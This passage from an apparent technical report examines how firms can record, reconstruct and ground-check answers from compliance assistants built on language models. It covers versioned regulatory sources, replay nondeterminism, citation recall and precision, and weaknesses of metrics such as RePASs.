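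Technical explanation methods only partly solve the problem. Some estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and others find a small change in the inputs that would have altered it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these explanations can be inaccurate and unstable, so that similar cases receive different explanations. There is also no generally accepted measure of an explanation's quality. A supervisor who required such explanations could receive a reassuring document that does not describe the model.

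They therefore suggest that supervisors recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance. A firm could use a complex model with limited explainability if the model performed better and the firm managed its risks through safeguards such as data governance, performance monitoring and human oversight. For high-stakes uses such as calculating regulatory capital, supervisors could restrict where firms use these models or set a minimum for the resulting capital requirement.

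The argument is persuasive for the internal workings of a compliance assistant, since an officer can check an answer against the cited provision without knowing how the model produced it. A firm would gain little by choosing a weaker language model just because its calculations were easier to describe.

The proposed trade-off does not justify leaving out the sources. It assumes that greater explainability reduces performance, and there is no evidence that citations do so. In the EU AI Act challenge, the assistant with the most complete answers also had the best citations. The safeguards also have limits, because legal questions often have no agreed answer to monitor performance against, and it is uncertain how well human reviewers catch errors.

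### How the requirements compare

| Instrument | Legal force | Explanation | Records | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers regime and FCA rules | Binding | No express duty for AI answers | Orderly business records | Managers must take reasonable steps |
| PRA SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for certain banks and investment firms | Affects a model's complexity rating | Model inventory and documentation | Independent validation and a named senior manager |
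| EU AI Act, high-risk systems only | Binding; Annex III duties start 2 December 2027 | Information for the firm using the system and for people affected by certain decisions | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Required in the design and in use |
| DORA | Binding | None specific to AI | Supplier register and incident records | Management responsible for technology risk |
| MiFID II | Binding on member states, which impose it on investment firms | None specific to AI | Services, transactions and listed compliance records | Independent compliance function |
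| OSFI E-23 | Guideline from 1 May 2027 | In proportion to risk | Model inventory and documentation | Independent review and monitoring |
| MAS proposal | Proposed guidelines | In proportion to risk | AI inventory and documentation | In proportion to risk |
| HKMA and SFC guidance | Supervisory guidance | Appropriate to the use | HKMA principles call for audit logs | Human review for specified higher-risk uses |

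## What must the record of an answer contain?

None of the supervisors discussed so far gives a complete list of what a firm should store when an assistant answers a question about the rules, so the firm has to decide. A practical starting point is what people will want to know months later. A reviewer may doubt the answer, an internal auditor may trace a setting back to it, or an examiner may ask who approved it. The answer record is the stored data that lets them reconstruct and review that one answer.

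| Later question | What the firm has to store |
|---|---|
| Who asked, and why? | User, role and purpose |
| What did they ask, and about which date? | The question as typed and the date it concerns |
| What did the system search for? | Its rewritten search queries and any filters |
| Which text did the model receive? | Each passage, with its document version and effective dates |
| Did the search find the right rule and then drop it? | Rejected passages, with rank and reason |
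| What shaped the wording? | The full prompt, model version and settings |
| What did the model write? | The raw answer and its citations |
| Did any check give a warning? | The result of each check |
| What did people change or approve? | Edits, approver and time |
| Who relied on the answer? | The emails, policies or system settings that used it |

Some of these entries are easy to get wrong. If the firm keeps only the edited answer, nobody can tell later whether the model or the reviewer left out an exception. A log can also contain settings that the system never used. Khatchadourian (2026) found in *Replayable Financial Agents* that his test logs gave a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, although the program never sent them that setting. (Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words.) The firm should therefore log the request as sent, with every template filled in.

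How an answer is later used is probably the hardest entry to complete, because the assistant cannot track what an officer does with text she has copied. A firm could ask her to include the answer's reference number in any email or change request that relies on it.

### Which version, and on which date

A document's title does not identify a rule, because the text under that title changes. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) treats a document as out of date if another one replaced it on or before the date the question concerns. To apply this test, a firm needs only a dated list of which document replaced which. That may be enough for internal policies, which firms usually reissue whole, but an amendment to a directive often changes one paragraph and leaves the rest in force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) sets a stricter standard for legal texts. For each version of a provision,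 the system should identify the legal event that brought it into force and any event that ended or suspended it.

The record should contain both the date the question concerns and the date someone asked it. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the applicable version of a rule generally depends on when the relevant events happened. An auditor who asks in 2027 whether the firm could delete a recording in 2025 needs the rule as it stood in 2025.

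Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, tested this with questions on French tax law whose answers depended on an earlier or later version of an article. A standard system retrieved the applicable version 0% of the time, while their system, which searched multiple versions, scored 98.3%. The 0% results largely from the test's design, since the current text contained the right answer to only one of the scored questions. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that a system can usually find the right version if the firm has kept it. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), the system took a date from each question and searched only the law in force on that date. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed this filter.

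### The record of a bad answer

Suppose the investment firm in the running example has an internal recording policy. Version 3 told staff to delete recordings after five years. Version 4 replaced it on 1 July 2026 and added that staff must keep a recording for up to seven years if the supervisor requests it. Nobody loaded version 4 into the assistant. In September, an archive administrator asks how long to keep recordings of client order calls, and the firm stores this record:

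| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| User and purpose | Archive administrator; setting a deletion date |
| Question | "How long do we keep recordings of client order calls?" |
| Date asked and date concerned | 14 September 2026 for both |
| Search query and filter | "retention period recordings client orders"; documents in force on 14 September 2026 |
| Passages sent to the model | Recording Policy version 3, section 4.2, in force from 1 March 2022, no end date; four passages on other subjects |
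| Relevant passage rejected | Directive 2014/65/EU, Article 16(7), last subparagraph; ranked seventh, cut-off at five |
| Prompt, model and settings | Full text of the prompt; model name and version; temperature 0 |
| Raw answer | "Keep the recordings for five years. After that the firm may delete them." |
| Citations | Recording Policy version 3, section 4.2, for both sentences |
| Checks | Grounding check: both claims supported. Date check: passed |
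| Edits and approval | No edits; approved by a compliance officer on 14 September |
| Later use | Archive deletion rule set to five years on 16 September |

In March 2027, an auditor compares the record with the firm's list of policy versions and sees that version 3 had expired more than ten weeks before the question. The date filter did not exclude it because its end date was missing. The model reported its source correctly, and the grounding check correctly passed the answer. The fault was in the index, so a better model would not have helped. The auditor can also see that the search found Article 16(7) but ranked it too low. The firm also has to correct the deletion rule before the archive destroys anything the supervisor has asked for, which the auditor can see as well.

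A link to the policy's intranet page would have misled the auditor, because in March 2027 it opens version 4, which includes the seven-year extension. The model would appear to have been given the full rule and left out half of it. For the same reason, the firm should correct the missing end date in a new, dated entry rather than inside the old record, so that the record still shows what information the system had in September.

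### Reconstructing and replaying

A person reconstructs an answer by reading the stored material and following what happened. The firm can also replay the answer, which means running the system again under the same conditions and comparing the result with the record. The auditor above needs only a reconstruction. Replay is more useful to an engineer who has changed the search and wants to know whether the old question now gets a better answer.

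Replay can fail even if the firm has kept every input. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, the output can vary. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

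In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on three types of graphics processor (GPU), the chips that run most language models. They gave three small models the same maths and science problems at temperature zero. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of problems. They counted any difference in wording, so many of the answers may have meant the same thing.

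Other customers' requests can also affect the output. Providers process requests in batches, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of the calculations. Fixing the random seed (the starting number for the random choices) does not prevent this. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which a large model at temperature zero gave 80 different completions to 1,000 identical requests.

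Inputs that look identical may differ. One model tested by Cooper and colleagues came with a template that inserted the current date into the prompt. When a test ran past midnight, the new date alone could change the output for up to 37.6% of problems. A vendor may also update a model under the same name or withdraw the old version, which makes an exact replay impossible.

None of the rules described in this report requires a firm to generate the same text twice, although some researchers treat exact repetition as a regulatory requirement. Khatchadourian and Franco ran financial tasks 16 times under each set of conditions and found that two small models always gave identical output at temperature zero, while a model with 120 billion parameters did so only 12.5% of the time. They classify the large model as non-compliant, which goes further than the rules do. Consistency also doesn't show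 that an answer is correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time.

Cooper and colleagues also built a fix that reduced differences between GPU types to at most 0.08% of problems. A firm that rents a model from a vendor cannot install it, because the firm does not control the software that runs the model.

Such a firm can keep the raw answer and replay the steps around it, running the stored query against a saved copy of the index and repeating the checks on the stored text. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, did something similar with trading strategies built by AI. They reran each strategy's tests but reused the AI reviewer's saved recommendation, which reproduced the decision in all 44 cases.

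### Where a citation attaches

A citation is easiest to use when it is attached to a single claim and points to a short passage. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) points out that standard RAG systems may not show which source supports which claim. If an answer cites only "Directive 2014/65/EU", a compliance officer has to search nearly a hundred articles for the right sentence. A citation to the last subparagraph of Article 16(7) takes her straight to it. If one citation follows two sentences, she also has to guess whether it covers both.

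When an answer cites a table, the citation should identify the cell and include its row and column headings. A cell that contains only "5" means nothing without them, and software can lose them when it converts a table to plain text. The firm should also keep an image of the original page in case the conversion went wrong.

A system can add citations while it writes or afterwards. To cite while writing, the model receives passages with identifiers and names one for each claim, and a program can reject any identifier that was not in the list. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tested this on anti-money-laundering alerts. Citation validity was 0.62 out of 1 without retrieval, 0.96 with retrieval, and 0.98 in the full system, which also rejected invalid citations. Support from the cited evidence was lower, at 0.88 even in the full system, so a valid identifier can still point to a passage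 that does not support the claim.

If the system adds citations after writing an answer, it runs a separate search for a passage that matches each sentence. This can supply a source for a true statement that the model made from memory, but it can also attach a respectable source to a sentence that was not based on it. The record should state which citation method the system used, because an auditor may otherwise assume that the model had the cited passage when it wrote the answer.

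### Two published designs

*An Auditable LLM-RAG Architecture for Financial Document Intelligence and Decision Support* includes one of the few published tests of whether such records are complete. The system keeps a processing log and stores with each answer the identifiers and positions of the retrieved passages, their search scores and the results of its checks. The researchers tested it on held-out questions from their own collection of 312 financial documents, such as annual reports and regulatory filings, and also deliberately interrupted its processing.

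| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Statements with at least one citation | 98.7% |
| Citations that lead to a stored passage and its position | 97.8% |
| Answers with complete scores, check results and stored output | 99.1% |
| Documents with a complete processing log | 99.4% |
| Interruptions from which the system recovered without duplicates | 29 of 30 |

The most common fault was a missing citation on a secondary, explanatory sentence. This matters in compliance because a sentence such as "after that the firm may delete them" could easily be mistaken for explanation, when it actually states a permission that needs a citation.

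These figures measure the record, not the answer. The system normally gives the model the top five passages, which in the same tests included on average only 55% of the relevant ones. A record can therefore be complete even when the model answered without much of the relevant evidence. The researchers leave documents with several versions to future work, so they have not tested whether the design can catch a superseded rule.

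The system in *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) records more of the search. It stores a chain from each selected passage to its page, filing and company, and logs rejected candidates with the reason for rejection. Lunyakin tested it on 145 FinanceBench questions about company filings, using a small model and a pool of 189 pre-selected pieces of evidence. Its answers were no more accurate than those from plain keyword search (11% against 12% by a strict automatic count). Its citations were somewhat better, scoring 0.515 out of 1 for agreement with the expected sources against 0.463 for keyword search, but a reviewer would still find about half of them wrong or missing.

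The test also shows why the record should include dates. When a question named a fiscal period, 20.5% of the evidence that Lunyakin's system selected came from a different period. The system used the period only as a factor in ranking, but it had a strict rule excluding other companies and selected no evidence about them. Its log also counts the eligible passages left out of the final selection but does not list them. In the example above, Article 16(7) would have been one of these passages, and the auditor would not have known that the search had found it.

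### Assistants that take many steps

An agentic assistant answering a question about call recordings might search the directive, then the national law, then the firm's policy, and stop when it judges that it has enough information. A reader cannot tell from the final answer whether the assistant skipped the national law, so the record must contain every search and tool call in order, with the request, the result, and any errors and retries.

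In one experiment by Khatchadourian, Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, handled 50 invented data problems three times each. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but used the same sequence of tools in only 26%. In a case about a negative trade price, all three runs decided to quarantine the data, but only the first called the tool that alerts a person. A firm that logged only the decisions could not have seen this difference.

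Recording the names of the tools is not enough either, since two searches with the same tool may concern different companies. Khatchadourian could not check whether the evidence supported the outputs, because his software had rewritten the logs of cases where the decision changed and left the tool results empty. An investigator would most want the tool results in those cases.

### Costs and conflicts

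The records need little storage if the firm keeps each document version once and refers to it by identifier. Lunyakin's system gave the model about 1,600 tokens per question, or roughly 6 kilobytes, so even storing the retrieved text with every answer would take only about 6 gigabytes for a million answers. Length is a bigger problem for the people who read the records. The same system logged 103,497 rejected candidates for 145 questions, more than 700 per question, and 93% of them concerned the wrong company. A reviewer needs a one-page summary that shows the rejected passages closest to selection and links to the rest.

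How a firm organises its files also affects whether anyone can use them. Mao and colleagues asked a language model to find specific evidence in their 44 records. The model found all of the evidence when the files were in order and linked by stage, but only 43.2% without that structure. Human auditors might do better with a disorderly archive, but they would take longer.

A firm may have to prove that nobody changed a record after a problem came to light. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) gives each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches its stored hash. In a test, the software detected all 2,000 alterations and took about 22 millionths of a second to record each entry. The hashes cannot show that an entry was true when it was recorded. Someone who controls the storage could also recalculate them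 to hide a change, unless the firm regularly deposits the latest hash with an outside party.

Permanent records can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires firms to keep personal data no longer than necessary and gives people a qualified right to erasure. One exception covers data that the law requires a firm to keep, but no law clearly requires most answer records, so a firm cannot rely on this exception for every log. The firm needs a reason and a retention period for each type of record. It can store names and questions separately and put only their hashes in the chain, so that deleting the text leaves the chain intact. A plain hash of a short text is not anonymous, because someone can guess the text and check whether its hash matches, so the firm should add a secret random value to the text before hashing it.

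Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential legal advice from courts and authorities. In some countries it may cover a question that a lawyer asks the assistant while preparing for a dispute, but it probably does not cover an administrator's routine question. If both questions go into a log that many employees and the vendor can read, the firm may find it harder to claim privilege for the lawyer's question. But if the firm marks every record as privileged, it cannot easily use those records to show an examiner that its controls work. Lawyers should therefore have a separate workspace with its own access rules.

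Finally, the vendor may hold data that the firm needs. A firm that runs its own search and rents only the model can log everything it sends and receives. If it buys a complete assistant, the vendor may show the answer and its citations but withhold the prompt, the rejected passages and the exact model version. According to *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026), a trail will often be partial because no single organisation controls a model's whole life. The firm should mark missing items "not supplied by vendor", since an auditor could take a blank entry to mean that nothing happened. Before signing the contract, the firm can ask the vendor to produce the full record of one answer from the trial period.

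## What must a grounding check establish about regulatory text?

In the September record, the grounding check passed both sentences of the bad answer because a superseded policy supported them. The check worked as designed, since it only compares an answer with the passages the model received. For an answer about the law, a firm needs to know more than whether those passages support it.

### Claims, evidence and verdicts

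A grounding check splits the answer into claims, searches the retrieved passages for evidence on each one, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it unsettled. Contradicted and unsettled claims are both hallucinations as the term is used here. Someone has to correct a contradicted claim, but an unsettled claim may be true and need only a better search.

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. "Keep each recording for up to seven years if the competent authority requests it" becomes wrong for most recordings if the splitter drops the "if" clause. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real financial requests, therefore requires each claim to stand on its own and keep the important qualifiers of the original sentence. A claim about a number must name what the number measures and keep any unit or period.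 The benchmark's auditing model can also report that a claim no longer matches the answer, so that nobody blames the assistant for a splitting error.

The number of claims also affects any overall score. The bad answer has two claims, and Article 16(7) supports one of them, so it scores 50%. If the assistant added four true but harmless sentences from the same article, the score would rise to 83% even though the answer would still contain the dangerous sentence.

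Many systems use a natural language inference (NLI) model to check whether a passage supports a claim. The model estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

### Citation recall and precision

When an answer has citations, the check can test them too. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defined two measures that researchers still use. For a statement *s* with a set of citations *C*, let supports(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the cited passages together support the statement and 0 otherwise.

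The citation recall of a statement *s* is 1 if its set of citations *C* is not empty and supports(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise. A citation *c* in *C* is irrelevant if supports(*c*, *s*) = 0 and supports(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1. The citation precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise.

The recall of an answer is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations. Here is an invented answer about call recordings with three statements and five citations:

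| Statement | Citations | Recall | Citations with precision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep recordings for five years. | Article 16(7); National Bank of Belgium page | 1 | Article 16(7) |
| The supervisor can extend this to seven years if it asks within the first five. | Article 16(7); ESMA Q&A | 1 | ESMA Q&A |
| After that the firm may delete them. | Article 16(7) | 0 | None |

Citation recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and citation precision is 2/5, or 0.40. The Belgian page loses its point because it concerns another kind of record. In the second row, the binding provision, Article 16(7), loses its point while the non-binding Q&A keeps its point. Article 16(7) does not contain the deadline for the request, so it cannot support the whole statement alone, but the Q&A can. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their test overlooks citations that support only part of a statement. A firm that used the test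 to remove surplus citations automatically could lose the ones its lawyers most need.

These measures can differ widely between answers that are about equally correct. Gao and colleagues had a 2023 version of ChatGPT answer factual questions from Wikipedia. When the model received the passages first, it gave 40.4% of the expected short answers, with a citation recall of 73.6%. When it answered from memory and a program attached the closest passage afterwards, it gave 38.3% of the expected answers, but citation recall fell to 26.7%. Current models would score higher, but the gap is a reason to be wary of citations that a system adds after writing the answer.

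### "Must" and "may"

Most NLI models were trained on sentences about facts. Regulations consist largely of obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and different inferences hold between them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on such inferences using deontic logic, which writes "one must do A" as O*A* and "one may do A" as P*A*. In the standard version of this logic, "you must post the letter" implies "you must post the letter or burn it", which is a well-known oddity.

 

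The statement "the firm must keep the recording or delete it" follows logically from the duty to keep the recording. A check that relied on logic alone would therefore pass it, although few people would accept it as advice.

Confusing a permission with a duty is a simpler error. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), a model turned a permission to close a complaint with the consumer's consent into a duty to close it. This happened with an early prompt and did not recur with later ones, but the researchers kept a separate review question about whether each obligation and permission was in the right place.

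Models also rely heavily on particular words to identify obligations. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that most models recognised an obligation in fewer than half of a set of sentences about duties when the prompt contained no word such as "must". With such a word, the share exceeded 90% for most models, but they also found more obligations in everyday sentences that expressed none. A model can therefore miss a duty in a regulation or find one that isn't there. "The firm is responsible for" can impose a duty without the word "must", while ESMA's guidance that the supervisor must make its request within five years limits the supervisor's power and requires nothing of the firm.

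Permissions are often harder to ground than duties. A single sentence in a regulation can establish that a firm must keep a recording. But unless a rule expressly allows deletion, the firm may delete the recording only if no rule requires the firm to keep it, and a few retrieved passages can rarely show that no such rule exists.

### Conditions, scope and dates

The condition that decides a case is often in another document. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) built a test from twelve Korean documents on publicly funded research, ranging from statutes to a practitioners' manual. An answer may need a duty from the statute, its conditions from a decree and a spending limit from a notice. Ju and Lee count the evidence as complete only when it includes the exceptions, penalties and other provisions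 that the governing rule brings in.

The researchers themselves found these links hard to record, and before correction, 38% of their reference sets contained a clause attributed to the wrong article. Their system makes the model write each claim under the identifier of the rule that governs it. This gives every claim a source, but a separate check must still establish that the source supports the claim.

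Definitions cause similar problems. MiFID II defines "competent authority" in Article 4, far from the retention rule. If an assistant writes "if an authority asks", staff could take that to include the police or the tax office. A check can detect the difference only if it is given the definition, which a search for call recordings is unlikely to retrieve.

A provision may also apply only to certain firms because of the chapter it belongs to. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) lists this among the things that similarity search misses, along with the provision's dates of validity. If the index stores a paragraph without its chapter heading, the check may accept a rule for fund managers as support for a claim about brokers. The same error can occur with jurisdiction, so each passage should carry a label for the country and type of firm it covers.

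Cymbler and colleagues use the term "temporal misgrounding" for citing the current version of a provision when another version applies to the question. In their French tax test, eleven models answered about 3% of questions correctly on average, both without documents and when they could retrieve only the current text. An NLI model cannot detect this error from the claim and the passage alone, because the two agree. The check has to compare the passage's dates with the date the question concerns.

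Rakhmasari and colleagues created training examples by corrupting good answers. They replaced an article with another from the same law, cited a version that was out of date or not yet applicable, or inserted an invented threshold. An ordinary grounding check will probably catch the invented threshold, but it will pass an answer based on an outdated provision if that provision is the source text it is given.

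### Checking the two answers

With the right passages available, the check gives these results for the two answers about call recordings:

| Answer | Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Keep each recording for five years | Article 16(7), last subparagraph | Supported |
| Good | The period starts when the recording is created | ESMA Q&A 1770 | Supported by guidance |
| Good | Keep it for up to seven years if the competent authority requests it | Article 16(7), last subparagraph | Supported |
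| Good | The authority must ask within the first five years | ESMA Q&A 1770 | Supported by guidance |
| Bad | Keep the recordings for five years | Article 16(7), last subparagraph | Supported |
| Bad | After that the firm may delete them | Article 16(7), last subparagraph | Contradicted |

The verdict depends on what the search returned. The full sentence from Article 16(7) contradicts an unconditional permission to delete, because the supervisor can extend the period. If the splitter had cut the sentence after "five years", the evidence would not have settled the claim. If the search had returned only version 3 of the firm's recording policy, the verdict would have been "supported", as it was in September. The firm therefore has to confirm that its sources are current and authoritative before it relies on a "supported" verdict.

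The good answer passes every test in the table but omits the national law that a particular firm would need. A check that only tests claims would not flag the omission.

### Finding what is missing

*H-CRSPV* (2026) gives a short proof that checking what an answer contains cannot show that it is complete. Suppose someone removes one critical requirement from a list and supplies valid evidence for all the others. A checker given only the remaining items will accept every one. To detect the gap, it needs a trusted list of all the requirements, or a way to reconstruct that list.

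An experiment in medicine suggests how large this blind spot is. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, made 500 pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked AI judges to score them. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

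Rewording the judge's instructions did not solve the problem. Having the model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped more. Two versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions, finding 25% and 37% of them, with false alarm rates of 2.7% and 6.2%. Regulations may be easier to check against in one respect, because they set out duties in numbered provisions, but someone still has to decide which duties the question concerns.

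#### The RePASs score

RePASs, the automatic measure that Gokhan and colleagues built for the Abu Dhabi questions, tries to include completeness. It has three components, each between 0 and 1:

- **Entailment (E).** For each sentence in the answer, an NLI model estimates the probability that each source sentence supports it. RePASs takes the highest probability for each answer sentence and averages these.
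- **Contradiction (C).** This uses the same calculation with the probability of contradiction.
- **Obligation coverage (O).** A classifier picks out the source sentences that state obligations. An obligation counts as covered if a second NLI model gives a probability above 0.7 that some answer sentence supports it. O is the share of obligations covered.

The final score combines them:

> RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

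For answers by human experts, the components were 0.837, 0.260 and 1.000, so the score was (0.837 − 0.260 + 1.000 + 1) / 3 = 0.859. The formula gives 0.333 to an answer with zeros for all three, so an irrelevant answer would still receive a third of the maximum score.

Another weakness is that the check can penalize an answer for leaving out something nobody asked about. The sentence in Article 16(7) that sets the retention period also requires the firm to give clients the records on request, which the good answer omits. If the second NLI model is strict, it will give that answer no credit for coverage because no sentence in it supports the whole obligation, but it would give full credit to an answer that copied the regulation's sentence word for word.

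#### How competitors raised the score

The entry by Chasandras and colleagues that copied obligations from its sources exploited this, using the same type of classifier to pick the sentences. The components show why it beat the experts:

| Answers | E | C | O | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.837 | 0.260 | 1.000 | 0.859 |
| Obligations joined together | 0.986 | 0.096 | 0.951 | 0.947 |
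| Best of several drafts, then revised | 0.446 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o baseline | 0.769 | 0.238 | 0.220 | 0.583 |
| Obligations rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 0.375 | 0.110 | 0.423 | 0.562 |

Sentences copied from the source text are supported by it, rarely contradict it and cover nearly every obligation the classifier finds, but they may not answer the question. When the team had a model rewrite the obligations as parts of an answer, the RePASs score fell below the baseline, which suggests that the metric is sensitive to wording as well as content.

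The team's most readable system generated several drafts, kept the one with the highest RePASs, removed sentences that seemed to contradict the sources and inserted missing obligations. Its RePASs was 0.056 higher than the baseline's, but its entailment score was much lower, at 0.446 against 0.769. The gain came from covering more obligations and avoiding apparent contradictions. Because the team used RePASs both to choose drafts and to score the final answers, the gain is weak evidence that a compliance officer would prefer the system's answers.

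Copying can also defeat citation measures. Gao and colleagues found that an answer gets almost perfect citation scores if it only repeats the top retrieved passage and cites that passage. They also measured fluency and correctness, and at least one of these measures exposed each shortcut they tried. A firm that scores its assistant should likewise test whether the answer addresses the question.

### Different checks for different claims

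Comparing sentences is also a poor way to check a calculation. An answer may give a gross margin of 62.4% when the source contains only revenue and costs. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) describes a system for questions about company filings that sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinated claims the system caught with the share of its flags that were correct.

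| Type | Example | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $42.3 billion | Match the value to a table cell | 88.1% |
| Temporal | Revenue declined in the third quarter | Extract and compare the period | 92.3% |
| Entity and attribute | Jane Smith is the finance chief | Match the person to the role | 95.6% |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% in a year | Recompute the change | 89.7% |
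| Regulatory | A reference to an SEC rule | Look the rule up in a database | 91.8% |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% | Rebuild the formula and recompute | 90.2% |

To check a computational claim, the system picks one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs in the tables and repeats the calculation, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. On 200 such claims, it caught every error, while a general-purpose method caught 57%. The same approach would suit regulatory questions about capital ratios or reporting deadlines, if the firm wrote the templates.

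The regulatory check is less useful for compliance than its score suggests. It typically looks for invented references, but a rule can exist without supporting the claim. The evidence is also thin, because the test contained only about 20 hallucinated regulatory claims (8.3% of the regulatory claims, which were 5.2% of all 4,847 claims).

#### A smaller detector

Checking every claim with a large model is slow and expensive. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o label 3,200 examples and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter model, a process known as distillation. The smaller model checked a claim in 0.34 seconds instead of 6.1. It caught 90.2% of hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 91.4%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4o.

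The detector did much worse when the false number was within 5% of the true one, catching only 71.4% of errors. Just over half of its false alarms involved cautious wording such as "may" in risk disclosures. That is a concern for regulatory text, where "may" usually grants permission, though nobody has tested this detector on rulebooks.

#### Rewriting flagged claims

FinGround also replaces the claims it flags. It locates each one in the answer, searches again if necessary, and writes a new version that cites a paragraph or table cell. Of 300 rewritten claims, 93.2% were grounded, and 4.1% contained a new error. In one example, the system rewrote a change in operating margin as 1.2 percentage points when the correct figure was 1.1.

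When sources conflict, FinGround uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This makes sense for restated accounts but not for law. ESMA's 2016 guidance is newer than the 2014 directive but cannot override it. An auditor asking about 2025 also needs the text that applied then. A compliance assistant would be safer with FinGround's other mode, which removes unsupported claims without replacing them, although removing a badly worded exception leaves the reader with an unconditional rule.

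#### The pilot

Twenty-four analysts in equity research and compliance at one firm used the system for four weeks. They asked 1,847 questions about 43 filings and reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, more than half of them in calculations. Guo and colleagues give a miss rate of 3.8%, but 27 is only 1.5% of the questions, so the rate must have a different denominator, which they do not specify. The rate also includes only misses that the analysts noticed.

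The analysts liked citations to a specific table cell, which let them check a figure in seconds instead of minutes. They most valued explanations that showed the two conflicting values side by side, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer.

### Grounded but wrong

Guo and colleagues warn that a "supported" claim is consistent with the retrieved source, but the source itself may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested support and correctness separately in their November 2026 benchmark. They had 18 AI systems answer 230 financial questions and checked each claim in two stages. First, an auditing model looked for support in the system's trace, the log of what it retrieved and calculated. The system's own reasoning did not count as evidence. The auditor then decided whether the claim was true, searching for outside sources if the trace was insufficient or conflicting.

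The audit sorts claims into four outcomes, shown here with examples about call recordings:

| Supported by the trace? | True? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any result | Grounded | "Delete after five years", from the superseded policy |
| No | Yes | Verified but ungrounded | The seven-year extension, from the model's memory |
| No | Cannot tell | Unverified | "Supervisors rarely request the extension" |
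| No | No | Hallucinated | "Keep every recording for seven years", from memory |

This definition of hallucination is narrower than the one used here, which covers all three ungrounded outcomes. Zhou and colleagues argue that if every ungrounded claim counted as a hallucination, 43% to 91% of the flags would be false alarms, depending on the system, because the flagged claims were true.

Whether those are false alarms depends on what the firm wants the check to do. If it only wants to catch false statements, a flag on the seven-year extension wastes a reviewer's time. If it requires that staff be able to check every statement against a source, the flag is correct. A good compromise is for the compliance assistant to search again for the missing source and show the claim only if it finds one.

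One benchmark answer stated that inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970. The claim was grounded, because the system had retrieved someone's reading notes with that figure. But the book the notes summarised gives about 2.5% for the period and uses 3% as an assumption about the future.

Such cases seem rare in the benchmark (231 of roughly 233,000 claims), but the audit probably undercounts them. In the second stage, the auditor may reuse the system's own evidence if it looks sufficient, so an outdated policy that conflicts with nothing else in the trace could pass both stages. For legal questions, the second stage should always use the official text in force on the relevant date.

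Experts agreed with the auditor on about 92% of the claims they reviewed at each stage, roughly as often as they agreed with one another. Most of the questions were about investments and markets, so the figure may not hold for disputed readings of a rule.

### What a traceable verdict contains

A detector's score is useful for deciding which answers a reviewer should read first. But the compliance officer cannot tell from a score of 0.6 which sentence in the bad answer to doubt, or whether the sources contradict that sentence or just don't address its claim. An engineer cannot use the score to find the faulty step, and if Article 16(7) changes, nobody can use it to find the answers that relied on the old text.

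Some detectors locate or describe the error in an answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) contrasts methods that give one verdict for the whole answer with those that mark suspicious phrases, and proposes a system that also links each phrase to the evidence. *HalluGraph* (2025) converts the sources and the answer into networks of entities and relations. It can flag, for example, a cited case that does not appear in the sources, or a statement attributed to the court that no retrieved paragraph supports.

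A verdict that someone else can check needs at least the claim, the passage, the relation between them and the reason. For the second sentence of the bad answer, it could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After five years, the firm may delete recordings of client order calls |
| Passage | Directive 2014/65/EU, Article 16(7), last subparagraph, as in force on 14 September 2026 |
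| Relation | Contradicts the claim |
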